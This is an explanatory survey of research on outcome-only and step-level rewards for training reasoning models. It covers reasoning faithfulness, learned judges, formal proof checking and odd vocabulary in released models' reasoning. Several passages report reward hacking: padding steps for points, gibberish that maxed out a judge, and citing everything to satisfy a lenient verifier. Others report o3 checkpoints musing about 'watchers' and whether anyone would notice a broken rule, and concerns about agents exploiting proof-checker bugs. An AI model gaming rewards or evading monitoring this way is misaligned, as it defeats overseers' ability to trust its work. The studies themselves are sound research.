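|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Without expert solutions, accuracy levelled off at about 30%. With the larger sets, it reached 50% to 63%. On the grid task, the model now wrote out the grid after each operation. Starting from rows 8 5 5 and 7 6 4, it reversed each row to get 5 5 8 and 4 6 7, then kept the last two columns.

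A model can't learn much about grids or Sudoku from two solutions, so their main effect was probably to show it a way to set out its work. The small model must already have been nearly able to write such steps, yet RLVR alone had moved it away from them. With more solutions, the model also learns methods for the tasks during fine-tuning, and the rise in accuracy may come more from those methods than from the clearer text.

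The second remedy needs no expert. Yu and colleagues added one of the two measures to the reward for each rollout:

total reward = outcome reward + α · sufficiency, or outcome reward + β · causal importance.

Weights of 1 worked best and made a perfect sufficiency score worth as much as a correct answer. Adding either measure to the reward generally raised the other too, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. Three more runs with β set to 0.8 gave similar final accuracy, although the outcome-only model was ahead at step 30. The extra reward didn't improve accuracy on tasks that the starting model almost never solved.

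A model can earn a reward for sufficiency by copying the question into its reasoning. Yu and colleagues therefore also scored the reasoning after removing any paraphrase of the question. Sufficiency still rose, which resolved most of the concern. The reward for causal importance is easier to satisfy with nonsense. One task asks for the fewest swaps that make a string of 0s and 1s alternate. A model trained with this reward wrote two lists containing about 40 unexplained numbers and then answered 557. An answer taken from such a list depends heavily on the text even though the text doesn't solve the problem.

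The finding that accuracy survives may not hold for every such reward. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) describes training a larger model, Qwen3-14B, with one reward for correctness and another for faithfulness, meaning how well the written reasoning reflects the way the model reaches its answer. Training could raise either reward when it was used alone, but when the two were added together they seemed to cancel out, and the model learned little.

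### Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) came to a more favourable view of outcome-only reward in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They asked whether the reasoning was valid, which Yu and colleagues did not. Their measure, CoT-pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts has both a correct answer and a correct chain of thought. If a model makes G attempts and D of them pass both tests, then

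CoT-pass@k = 1 − C(G − D, k) / C(G, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k things from n. Ordinary pass@k uses the same formula with the number of correct answers in place of D. Take the eight attempts at the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x, of which two were correct and one was sound. Pass@4 is 79%, while CoT-pass@4 is 50%.

Wen and colleagues compared a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RLVR on 17,000 maths problems. On the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination papers, the base model caught up with the trained one in pass@k and then overtook it as the number of attempts grew. The trained model stayed clearly ahead in CoT-pass@k, up to 1,024 attempts. The two models differed less on two easier sets of maths problems, and the trained model showed no improvement on a set with many physics questions.

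The two measures diverge because a base model with enough attempts will reach some right answers by bad reasoning. Every answer in this exam is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

Some correct answers with faulty reasoning may come from memory rather than luck. In one 2024 problem, each corner of an octagon is coloured red or blue at random, and the solver must find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a place that had been red. The base model counted 20, 40 and 46 suitable colourings with two, three and four blue corners. The correct counts are 28, 56 and 22. Both sets add up to 106, so the final answer was right. This exact match suggests that the answer may have been in the model's pretraining data. The gap in CoT-pass@k was especially large on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base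 model's training data ended.

The grader was another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. It checked each chain of thought three times for missing steps and errors in calculation, logic and concepts. Wen and colleagues reported results under three rules, accepting a chain if it passed at least one check, a majority or all three. They note that the chance of accepting a bad chain under the strictest rule is the cube of the chance in a single check. A 20% error rate would fall to 0.8%. That calculation assumes the errors are independent, but one model checking the same text three times may well miss the same flaw each time.

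In the 2026 version of their paper, Wen and colleagues also checked some of the grader's verdicts by hand, choosing problems where the model had found a few correct answers but the grader had rejected the reasoning behind all of them. These checks can show that the grader was right to reject the base model's solutions. They are less useful for finding flaws the grader missed in the trained model's solutions, and such misses could also widen the gap. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model may instead have learned to write reasoning in which this particular grader can't find errors.

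Another experiment did not rely on the grader to measure the quality of the reasoning. The team fine-tuned fresh copies of the base model on chains of thought collected at different stages of RLVR, then tested the copies on new problems. Copies trained on chains from later stages performed better, and the copy trained on chains from the finished model nearly matched that model's accuracy. Even chains that the grader had marked as flawed became more useful for training copies as RLVR went on. The written reasoning had therefore improved in some way that another model could learn from, whether or not every line was valid.

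### How often right answers rest on flawed reasoning

To see when the improvement occurred, Wen and colleagues repeated the training that produced DAPO-Qwen-32B. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning began to rise immediately, and CoT-pass@k on the 2024 examination improved noticeably within 20 steps, or 320 updates to the network. Their theorem explains this on the condition that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does, which the averaging argument for lucky errors also requires.

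The improvement was incomplete. After 400 steps, the model answered most of its training questions correctly almost every time, but across these questions the median share of correct answers with sound reasoning was only about 0.7. The model learns nothing from a group of rollouts with identical scores, so an outcome-only reward cannot remove the remaining flaws on such a question.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured false positives more directly in *FAPO*. They used Qwen3-32B to check correct rollouts from three models before the training under study, and found at least one invalid step in 20% to 40% of them. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an outcome-only reward. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct rollouts that were false positives stayed at about 30%.

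Ding and colleagues tested their judge on solutions with known errors. It caught 90.8% of the false positives, and 85.1% of the solutions it flagged were false positives. If the same rates applied during training, a measured 30% would correspond to a true figure of about 28%, so the judge's mistakes would nearly cancel.

A model can reason better overall even if its rate of false positives stays constant. Suppose its accuracy rises from 20% to 60%, while 30% of its correct answers still come from flawed reasoning. Sound solutions then rise from 14% to 42% of all attempts, and flawed solutions with correct answers rise from 6% to 18%.

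The rate of flawed reasoning among correct answers also depends on how easy the answer is to guess. After outcome-only training of a 32-billion-parameter model, the judge found flaws in 15.5% of correct answers on the 2024 examination, 10.9% on the 2025 examination and 45.7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Human readers examined 20 correct answers from each set and found flawed reasoning in four from 2024, one from 2025 and ten from GPQA-Diamond. These samples are small, but they also show more flawed reasoning on multiple-choice questions than on questions where the model has to produce the answer itself.

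### Why the two studies disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things. The solution with the wrong triangle would fail Wen and colleagues' test, but it can score well on both of Yu and colleagues' measures. Conversely, a model might write a flawless solution to a puzzle after it has in effect settled on the answer. Its reasoning would then be valid but have no causal importance.

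The tasks also differ. A network can learn to rotate a small grid without writing out any reasoning, and the training runs without reasoning show that the same was true of many puzzles. A hard competition problem takes a long series of steps, each depending on the last, and few small models could solve one without writing out the steps. On such problems, good reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer, so the reward favours it. The same study that found many declines on puzzles also found a rise in both measures on hard maths problems, which supports this explanation.

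How the model reasoned before training also matters. Across the 40 puzzles, the correlation between scores before and after training was 0.62 for sufficiency and 0.40 for causal importance. The fine-tuning experiment gives causal evidence, because it changed the starting point but kept the later reward the same. Wen and colleagues examined a model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Further RLVR on maths improved its results on a single attempt but gave no clear advantage in CoT-pass@k when k was large. They suspect that the model had already learned most of what it could learn from such a reward.

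Neither team separated the effect of the task from that of the starting point. A further experiment could do so by lengthening the grid puzzle's list of operations until the model can no longer solve it without writing out steps. If the need for written steps is what matters, causal importance should start to rise during training at about that length, even without expert solutions.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) examines monitorability, which is how well an observer can follow a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning. It reports that RLVR improved monitorability with some training data but not with others. The gains were linked to a narrower range of outputs and more attention to the prompt, not to a stronger dependence on the reasoning. Reasoning text can therefore become more useful to a reader without becoming more important to the answer. Similarly, sufficiency rose in the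 7-billion-parameter model on tasks where causal importance stayed low.

That pattern makes it hard to predict what Yu and colleagues' measures would show in larger models. Greater ability might produce clearer reasoning, but it would also let a model solve more tasks without writing out its reasoning, which would lower causal importance. Their largest model had 7 billion parameters, and they limited reasoning to about a tenth of the average rollout length in *Olmo 3*. Two other papers deal with faithfulness, a broader property that includes causal importance. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that faithfulness often declined during reinforcement learning in models that take both images and text. By contrast, the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) says that in outcome-based training, faithfulness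 improves at first and then levels off well short of complete.

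## Experiments that also reward the steps

Ding and colleagues found that about 30% of the correct rollouts they examined after outcome-only training still contained an invalid step. An obvious remedy is to reward valid steps as well as correct answers. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues tested this in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), two years before RLVR got its name.

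### Step feedback on school arithmetic

The DeepMind team trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model gets wrong. Trace error is the share of correct answers whose reasoning contains at least one wrong step. Human annotators judged the steps in 200 solutions per model.

One version of the model learned from final answers alone. It wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the team trained it on those with the right answer, then repeated the process. Another version learned to imitate human-written solutions, which supervises every step. Each then answered new problems by majority vote among 96 attempts. Their final-answer error rates were almost the same, at 23.5% for the first version and 22.3% for the second, but their trace error rates were 19.8% and 11.4%. The trace figures are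 rough, since the 19.8% falls to 7.9% if a step counts as wrong only when both annotators objected, and rises to 31.7% if one objection is enough.

Uesato and colleagues also trained two reward models to score a solution as it unfolds. They trained one on human labels for the steps of 1,560 solutions, and the other only on whether each solution ended in the right answer. Starting from the model that had imitated human solutions, they trained it further against each reward model separately, then used the same reward model to pick the best of 96 attempts. The step-trained reward model reduced final-answer error to 12.9% and trace error to 3.8%. The outcome-trained one did just as well, with 12.7% and 3.4%.

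The outcome-trained judge's scores agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. Fan and colleagues later relied on the same effect, but Uesato and colleagues warn that it may be specific to this set of problems. Training against an outcome-trained judge reached a trace error of 5.5% even without the human solutions. Having a judge that reads the steps mattered most, whichever labels it was trained on.

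### A better judge for choosing solutions

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or unclear, stopping at the first mistake in each solution. The judge trained on these labels estimates the chance that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates to score the solution, so a solution with ten steps at 95% each scores about 60%.

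Choosing among many solutions to each problem, this judge was right on 78.2% of 500 competition problems. It beat a judge trained on outcomes, and the gap widened as the number of solutions grew. On 234 questions from recent school and competition exams, with 100 solutions per question, the step-trained judge scored 72.9%, the outcome-trained judge 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%.

The two large judges had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with smaller ones. They gave every small judge the same solutions and used the large step-trained judge instead of people to supply the labels. Step labels produced the better judge at every data size, from one solution per problem to 200. Part of the advantage came from solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which a final-answer check labels as correct. When the large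 judge labelled whole solutions instead, the outcome-trained judges improved but still did worse than those trained on steps.

The model that wrote the solutions stayed fixed throughout, with no reinforcement learning, which limits what the result says about process rewards. Because the model was never trained on the judge's scores, a blind spot in the judge does harm only when a candidate solution happens to fall into it. In reinforcement learning, any rollout that falls into the blind spot gets a high score, and the model becomes more likely to write others like it.

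### Training against the judge

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, did train a model this way. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 and gave it 1 for a correct answer plus a weighted sum of a learned judge's step scores:

total reward = (1 if the answer is correct) + α · Σₖ (score of step k).

The resulting model was less accurate than one trained on correct answers alone. Its solutions grew longer and had more and more steps, many of them correct but unnecessary. When asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", each scoring above 0.9. Later steps were just a single word or an emoji. The judge gave these only 0.1 or 0.2, but any positive score increases the total. The whole response scored 146.42, and a correct answer could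 contribute only 1 point of that.

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. "Clip" subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a step scoring 0.98 gets a reward of 0 and a step scoring 0.2 gets -0.7, so padding can never increase the total reward. "Delta" rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, so the middle scores cancel in the sum. Jia and colleagues proved that a similar step reward, the change in the chance of success, is safe. Both repairs stabilised training in models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

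These repairs stop a model from collecting the same small reward repeatedly, but they can't correct a judge that is wrong about the content. Karpathy told Patel about a judge that gave full marks to gibberish. In his account, training went well until the reward suddenly jumped to its maximum, as if the model were solving every maths problem. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string the judge had not been trained on.

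The developers could add that string to the judge's training data with a score of zero, but Karpathy expected the new judge to have other weak spots. He thought they might become harder to find with each round, though he wasn't sure. He estimated that training against such a judge works for 10 or 20 updates but not for 100 or 1,000. The judge in his story scored whole solutions, so learned judges in general have this weakness, though process rewards depend on them more often.

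DeepSeek's researchers tried step rewards early in their work on R1 and dropped them. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- Deciding whether a step is correct is hard too. Labels from models weren't good enough, and labels from people couldn't keep up with the scale of training.
- A learned judge invites reward hacking, and retraining it takes computing power and complicates the whole procedure.

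The researchers add that models trained to judge individual steps are good at ranking finished solutions, which fits the OpenAI result. They also say that their own failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

Steps can be rewarded without a learned judge by comparing each one with a reference solution. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* tested this on a 0.5-billion-parameter model solving school word problems. A program rewarded each calculation that matched one in the reference solution and penalised answers that ran much longer than that solution. The model reached 63.7% accuracy with step rewards alone, compared with 53.8% with final-answer rewards alone.

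The step-only model's reasoning did not improve along with its accuracy. Its reasoning was logically well formed on about 10 of 45 sampled questions, compared with 18 for the outcome-only model and 25 for the model before training. The length of its reasoning also differed more from that of the reference solutions. Matching calculations one at a time doesn't reward a coherent argument. A mixture with 90% of the weight on steps and 10% on the answer did better, with well-formed reasoning on 27 questions and an accuracy of 61.1%. Reversing the weights lowered accuracy to 49.3%, below that of outcome-only training. The sample is too small to rank the mixtures with much confidence.

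### Keeping the final check in charge

More recent designs limit the influence of step scores so that high scores for reasoning cannot outweigh a wrong answer. The simplest way is to multiply scores instead of adding them. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses a learned judge to compare the model's work with human demonstrations, then multiplies the correctness score by a score from this judge. If a program passes its tests by a trick that the judge recognises, adding the scores gives 1 + 0 = 1, while multiplying them gives 1 × 0 = 0. On a programming task where such tricks were easy to learn, adding the scores continued to reward them, but multiplying did not. On a bug-fixing task, the choice made little difference.

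Another restriction is to compare steps only among rollouts with the same result. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from Amazon, centres the step scores separately for correct and incorrect rollouts. If two correct rollouts have step scores of 0.9 and 0.5, they get +0.2 and −0.2. Two incorrect rollouts with scores of 0.8 and 0.4 also get +0.2 and −0.2, so fluency doesn't give a wrong solution an advantage over correct ones.

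*Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses step scores only to filter rollouts. The training software keeps the rollouts whose steps and result agree, then rewards only the result. A correct answer with poor steps is a likely false positive, and the filter tends to remove it before the model learns from it.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) ties the reward for each step to the probability of reaching the correct answer. This makes it easier to tell which steps contributed to success, but it doesn't test whether the steps are valid, as we saw when two errors in our equation cancelled out.

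*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores only when every rollout for a problem fails, in which case the model would learn nothing from outcome-only rewards. The paper's 1.5-billion-parameter model produced no correct rollout for 45.6% of the problems in one training set, and still produced none for 39.9% after a full pass of outcome-only training. On these problems, VeriGate credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, then compares the total with the group average. When some rollouts succeed and others fail, the reward depends only on the final check.

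They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 and tested them on six sets of maths problems. The average accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

| Reward during training | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only (GRPO) | 24.8 | 42.0 |
| Final answer only, with a bias in GRPO corrected | 26.6 | not reported |
| Step scores only | 10.0 | 40.9 |
| Step scores only when every rollout fails (VeriGate) | 27.8 | 43.6 |

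The gains over ordinary GRPO are 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. Agrawal and colleagues report them as about 20% and 12%, which are averages of relative improvements. For the smaller model, about two-thirds of the gain came from one set of competition problems, and correcting the bias in GRPO achieved more than half as much without any step scores.

Replacing the final check with step scores did harm, and this effect is much larger than the other one in the table. On a set of hard problems, the judge used in training gave the step-only model's solutions an average of 0.51, but a second judge gave them 0.03. VeriGate's solutions scored 0.20 and 0.14. The step-only model had learned to score well with one particular judge. VeriGate is less exposed to this problem, but a rollout can still gain credit by adding steps with positive scores. VeriGate's proof of robustness doesn't rule this out, because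 it covers only distortions that affect the whole group of rollouts equally.

### Rewarding a model for finding its own faults

Many mathematical problems ask for a proof, so they have no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge such proofs. Experts first scored a set of proofs, giving 1 to those that were complete and rigorous, 0.5 to those with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to those with fatal flaws. The model then listed each proof's faults and gave it a score, and its reward was higher the closer that score was to the experts'.

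This reward also depended only on the outcome, so the judge could earn full marks by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. The team therefore trained a second judge to check whether the faults were real and whether they justified the score, and multiplied its rating into the first judge's reward. The average quality of the fault lists, as rated by the second judge, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. These quality ratings are not independent evidence, because they come from the same judge that was used in training.

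The team then used the judge to train a model that writes proofs. Left to assess its own work, the model tended to declare a proof correct even when the judge easily found flaws in it. So the team made it write an assessment after each proof and rewarded both parts:

reward = 0.76 · (score of the proof) + 0.24 · (accuracy of the self-assigned score) · (quality of the self-criticism).

A worthless proof earns 0 if the model claims it is perfect and 0.24 if the model correctly identifies its faults. A proof with minor errors earns at most 0.50 if the model claims it is perfect and 0.62 if the model admits the errors. A complete proof with an honest assessment earns 1, so the model gets the highest reward by finding and fixing any faults before it finishes.

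The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematical experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the judge used in training. Achieving them required a large search, with 64 candidate proofs per problem, 64 critiques of each proof and up to 16 rounds of revision. Shao and colleagues did not train a comparable model on final answers alone, so it is unclear how much the step-by-step judging contributed. Their results show that training against a learned judge can produce excellent proofs when developers keep retraining the judge on the model's newest attempts.

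### Formal proof as a check on every step

In a formal proof language such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks the whole argument. It accepts a proof only if every inference follows from the axioms and from results already proved. A reward based on this check is outcome-only in form, because the whole proof gets a single pass or fail. But a proof containing the two cancelling slips from our equation would fail at the miscopied sign, even if the final formula looked right. The check gives no partial credit, so a model that never completes a proof still has nothing to learn from.

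The largest example so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The mathematician Levent Alpöge wrote the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean, and released it on 20 November 2026. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

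Dozens of people compiled the code and several independent programs checked the proof, so nobody had to read its 17 million lines. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that the kernel had accepted all 175,187 files and that the main theorems relied on only three standard axioms. The Lean and Mathlib communities also used two separate tools to confirm that the proved theorem exactly matched the library's statement of the hypothesis. That comparison is essential because the kernel would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

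The kernel has to be trustworthy as well. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short burst of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had seen no agent do so unless asked to, but built a checker in response whose own correctness is formally proved. This checker was one of the programs that accepted Alpöge's proof.

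Even a perfect kernel accepts a long proof as readily as a short one, and it accepts the same argument repeated in a thousand files. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, includes a chart of how much each file repeats the one before it. The kernel doesn't check readability either. Maier (2026) pointed out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge published a four-page note and the source code but no paper. The map uses an outside reader's reconstruction to show where each stage of the argument seems to be, and marks some of its matches as weak evidence. Anyone who wants to know why the hypothesis is true still has to extract an explanation from the code.

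### What a mistaken judge costs

Most tasks have no kernel, so developers must use a judge that is sometimes wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of different mistakes by the judge, using a task where a program can also compute the true score. In this task, a set of rules allows or blocks a software agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool it uses and the user's role. A 4-billion-parameter model explains each decision by citing the features responsible. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can work out exactly which features matter.

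The true score combines precision P, the share of cited features that matter, with recall R, the share of the needed features that the model cites:

score = 2PR / (P + R), less any penalties for length or a wrong decision.

Suppose three features determine a decision and the model cites eight, including those three. Precision is 0.375, recall is 1 and the score is about 0.55. A more lenient judge that checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision would give full marks.

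The model began with a true score of 0.731. After 150 updates with the exact reward, it averaged 0.871 across two runs on rule sets it had not seen in training. When rewarded only for the right decision, it ended at 0.714. It already got nearly every decision right, so in 137 of the 150 updates all its rollouts scored the same and it learned nothing from them. The step reward solved this problem by distinguishing good from bad explanations of the same correct decision, which more outcome-only training could not have done.

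With the lenient judge, the measured score rose to 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667, as the model learned to cite almost everything. In a test before training, this judge had preferred the worse of two explanations 21% of the time, compared with 50%, the rate expected by chance, for the outcome-only check. Yet the model trained with the lenient judge finished with a lower true score than the one trained with the outcome-only check, 0.667 against 0.714. That gap isn't decisive with 96 test cases, but the excess citations also appeared in repeated runs with other settings, and the true score was lower than with exact rewards in all ten.

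A language model used as judge did no harm in this experiment, but its task was much easier than that of Karpathy's judge. It only had to identify which features an explanation cited, and the program checked whether they were the right ones. Splitting the work this way may be a practical compromise wherever a program can check part of the reasoning.

The direction of a judge's errors therefore matters as well as their number. Random errors weaken the training signal, as lucky answers do in outcome-only training, but a model can learn to exploit consistent leniency. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports an example with a faulty checker. Before reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 69.5% of a model's responses, and 30.5% were correct. After training on just 320 rollouts, it accepted 99.4%, and only 2.2% were correct.

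## Strange reasoning text in released models

DeepSeek published the full reward it used for R1-Zero, so the model is an unusually clear example of how outcome-only training affects writing. R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read, and some solutions switched between English and Chinese.

### Two languages in one solution

*DeepSeek-R1* attributes the switching between English and Chinese to the base model, which was trained on text in several languages, especially those two. The reward did not encourage the model to keep a solution in one language.

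The team trained the later model, R1, to write more readably. It began with supervised fine-tuning on thousands of solutions in a conversational style. Some of these came from R1-Zero itself, after human annotators had filtered and corrected them, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's reasoning. The reinforcement learning that followed included an extra score:

language reward = (words in the target language) / (all words in the chain of thought).

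The language score can rarely make up for a wrong answer. A correct solution with a fifth of its words in Chinese earns 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, while a wrong one entirely in English earns 1. The language score matters most when the answers are equally good. Suppose all 16 rollouts for a problem are correct and one is a fifth Chinese. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, that rollout gets an advantage of −3.87, the same as if it were the only wrong answer among the 16. With an outcome-only reward, all 16 would earn the same reward, so the model would learn nothing from this group.

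DeepSeek tested the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from R1's solutions. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on, whereas its language stayed consistent with the reward. Maths scores were about the same either way, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward.

The experiment supports a modest form of the first claim, that a model can drift away from a single language when its reward doesn't favour one. It is much weaker evidence that switching languages helps a model reason. Performance fell in coding but not in maths, and a score based on counting words may interfere with text full of code. A second reward also competes with the first for influence over each update. To show that mixing helps, researchers would have to translate the mixed passages into one language and see whether accuracy fell.

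The language reward also doesn't measure clarity. A solution written entirely in English can be impossible to follow, and one that switches languages may be clear to a bilingual reader.

### The vocabulary of o3

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in April 2025, reasoned mostly in English but used it strangely. A discussion of the forum essay *the unintelligibility is ours* quotes one example, "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". OpenAI doesn't normally show users its models' raw reasoning, but it gave access to Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models.

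Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined versions of o3 saved during the reinforcement learning that built up its abilities, before any safety training. The words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare early on but became more common, and they increasingly referred to whatever might be grading or monitoring the model. In one test, the model was told not to use code for intermediate calculations. It considered whether anyone would notice, and wrote "They can inspect vantage of conversation".

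The model also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, in passages about deception, evaluation or alignment. Across five tests, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". These changes of meaning are harder to detect than obvious nonsense because a word like "scoreboard" looks normal on its own. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found these terms only after extensive reading by hand.

In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Schoen discussed other recurring words, including "craft", "gloom" and "marinade". Their use grew even faster on ordinary science questions than on alignment tests. Their meanings varied with context and never became fixed. His best guess was that they resemble the shorthand in a person's private notes, rather than an attempt to hide something.

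DeepSeek published the full reward for R1-Zero, but OpenAI has not done so for o3. The saved versions therefore show that unusual vocabulary grew during reinforcement learning, but they don't show whether rewarding only final results caused this.

### A study of 14 models and its rerun

Jose (2025) compared 14 models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* and concluded that models trained on outcomes often write illegible reasoning. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning, then gave coherent answers. The reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models was easier to read. Among models with the same kind of training, larger ones tended to be less legible, and legibility fell as questions got harder. When Jose cut the reasoning off at a threshold of legibility, accuracy dropped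 by 53%, which suggested that the illegible text helped the models reach their answers.

The result for R1 surprised nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who had used the model a great deal and usually found its reasoning fluent. Jose's examples included "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one", which looked like the output of a badly configured server. Anyone can download R1, so many companies host it. Jose had used it through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to these companies.

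nostalgebraist (2026), in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, ran Jose's code again with a different host, Novita instead of Targon. R1 made three attempts at each of 100 questions from GPQA-Diamond, without the multiple-choice options. GPT-4o then scored the reasoning, giving higher scores to text that was harder to read.

| | Targon (Jose's run) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
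| Reasoning scored 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The 20.3% is nostalgebraist's count from Jose's data, whereas the paper reports 29.4%. No rollout from Novita scored above 5. GPT-4o criticised the three rollouts that scored 5 for clumsy chemical notation and repetitive explanations, not gibberish.

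R1 was more accurate on Novita, which suggests that the other host was at fault. A damaged version of R1 that happened to write more clearly should have been less accurate. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both hosts stored the model's numbers at the same reduced precision, so precision doesn't explain the difference.

On the questions where Targon's reasoning had been least legible, Targon got 78% wrong and Novita got 48% wrong. Part of this gap probably comes from how the questions were chosen, since almost any other host would look better on questions where Targon did especially badly. The overall figures in the table don't have this problem.

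Jose found the rerun "pretty convincing" and accepted that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its conclusions. He wrote that he should have tested R1's abilities on different hosts before choosing one. Others had also told him that GPT-4o gave inflated scores to some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow, though he thought this was a smaller problem.

The evidence therefore no longer supports the finding that R1 often writes gibberish. The comparison across models is also weaker, since a hosting fault can look like a property of the model. The link with difficulty may partly reflect the judge's bias against dense text. Jose thought the results for Alibaba's model depended less on the host, but he wasn't confident. The rerun didn't cover R1-Zero, whose language mixing DeepSeek had reported independently.

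Jose also defended his evidence that models get some use out of illegible reasoning. Such text could help a model reach an answer even if readable reasoning would help it more, and nostalgebraist agreed that the rerun hadn't tested this. In another of Jose's experiments, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, legibility barely correlated with accuracy overall. The correlation was positive on some questions and negative on others.

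The 53% drop is hard to interpret because stopping at an unreadable passage also removes any useful reasoning after it. A fairer test would also stop fully readable solutions after the same number of tokens, to measure how much of the loss comes from stopping early.

*What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a forum post from April 2026, reports similar difficulties in reproducing the behaviour in open models and in using AI judges to detect it. Definitions of legibility also differ. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) examines how well weaker models can use a stronger model's reasoning. A text could pass that test even if GPT-4o rated it as untidy.

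### What could produce such text

If faulty hosting is the cause, the same model should write gibberish on one host and clear text on another, and be less accurate where it writes gibberish. R1 fits this prediction. The coherent final answers in Jose's study fit less well, because faulty hosting should garble those too. But nostalgebraist had seen garbled answers elsewhere, and an answer is usually much shorter than the reasoning before it, so an occasional fault may not affect it. Faulty hosting is an unlikely explanation for o3, because OpenAI itself tracked the model's strange vocabulary across saved versions.

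A commenter on the essay that discussed o3's "illusions" suggested instead that o3's language drifted slowly because nothing gave it an incentive to stay humanlike. If so, odd habits should build up gradually, differ from one training run to another and be removable with little loss. The gradual growth of o3's vocabulary fits this explanation, as does the increasing language mixing in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model.

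Purely random drift tends to make rare choices rarer, so it is a poor explanation for the rise of a rare word. In a 2026 forum exchange about o3, one participant cited a count in which "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in the model's reasoning as in web text. Something other than chance probably made the word more common. It may have helped the model, or the network may have linked it to something that did, which is consistent with Huang and colleagues' calculation.

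Schoen's comparison with private notes implies that the words are useful to the model even if readers can't follow them. If so, deleting them should reduce accuracy, and they should be more common on problems that require more reasoning. Their rapid growth on science questions is consistent with this. Paraphrasing them in plain English would then test whether the odd wording matters or only its content. Many developers also penalise long reasoning, which could encourage shorthand, but a length penalty probably wouldn't produce repetition such as "disclaim disclaim".

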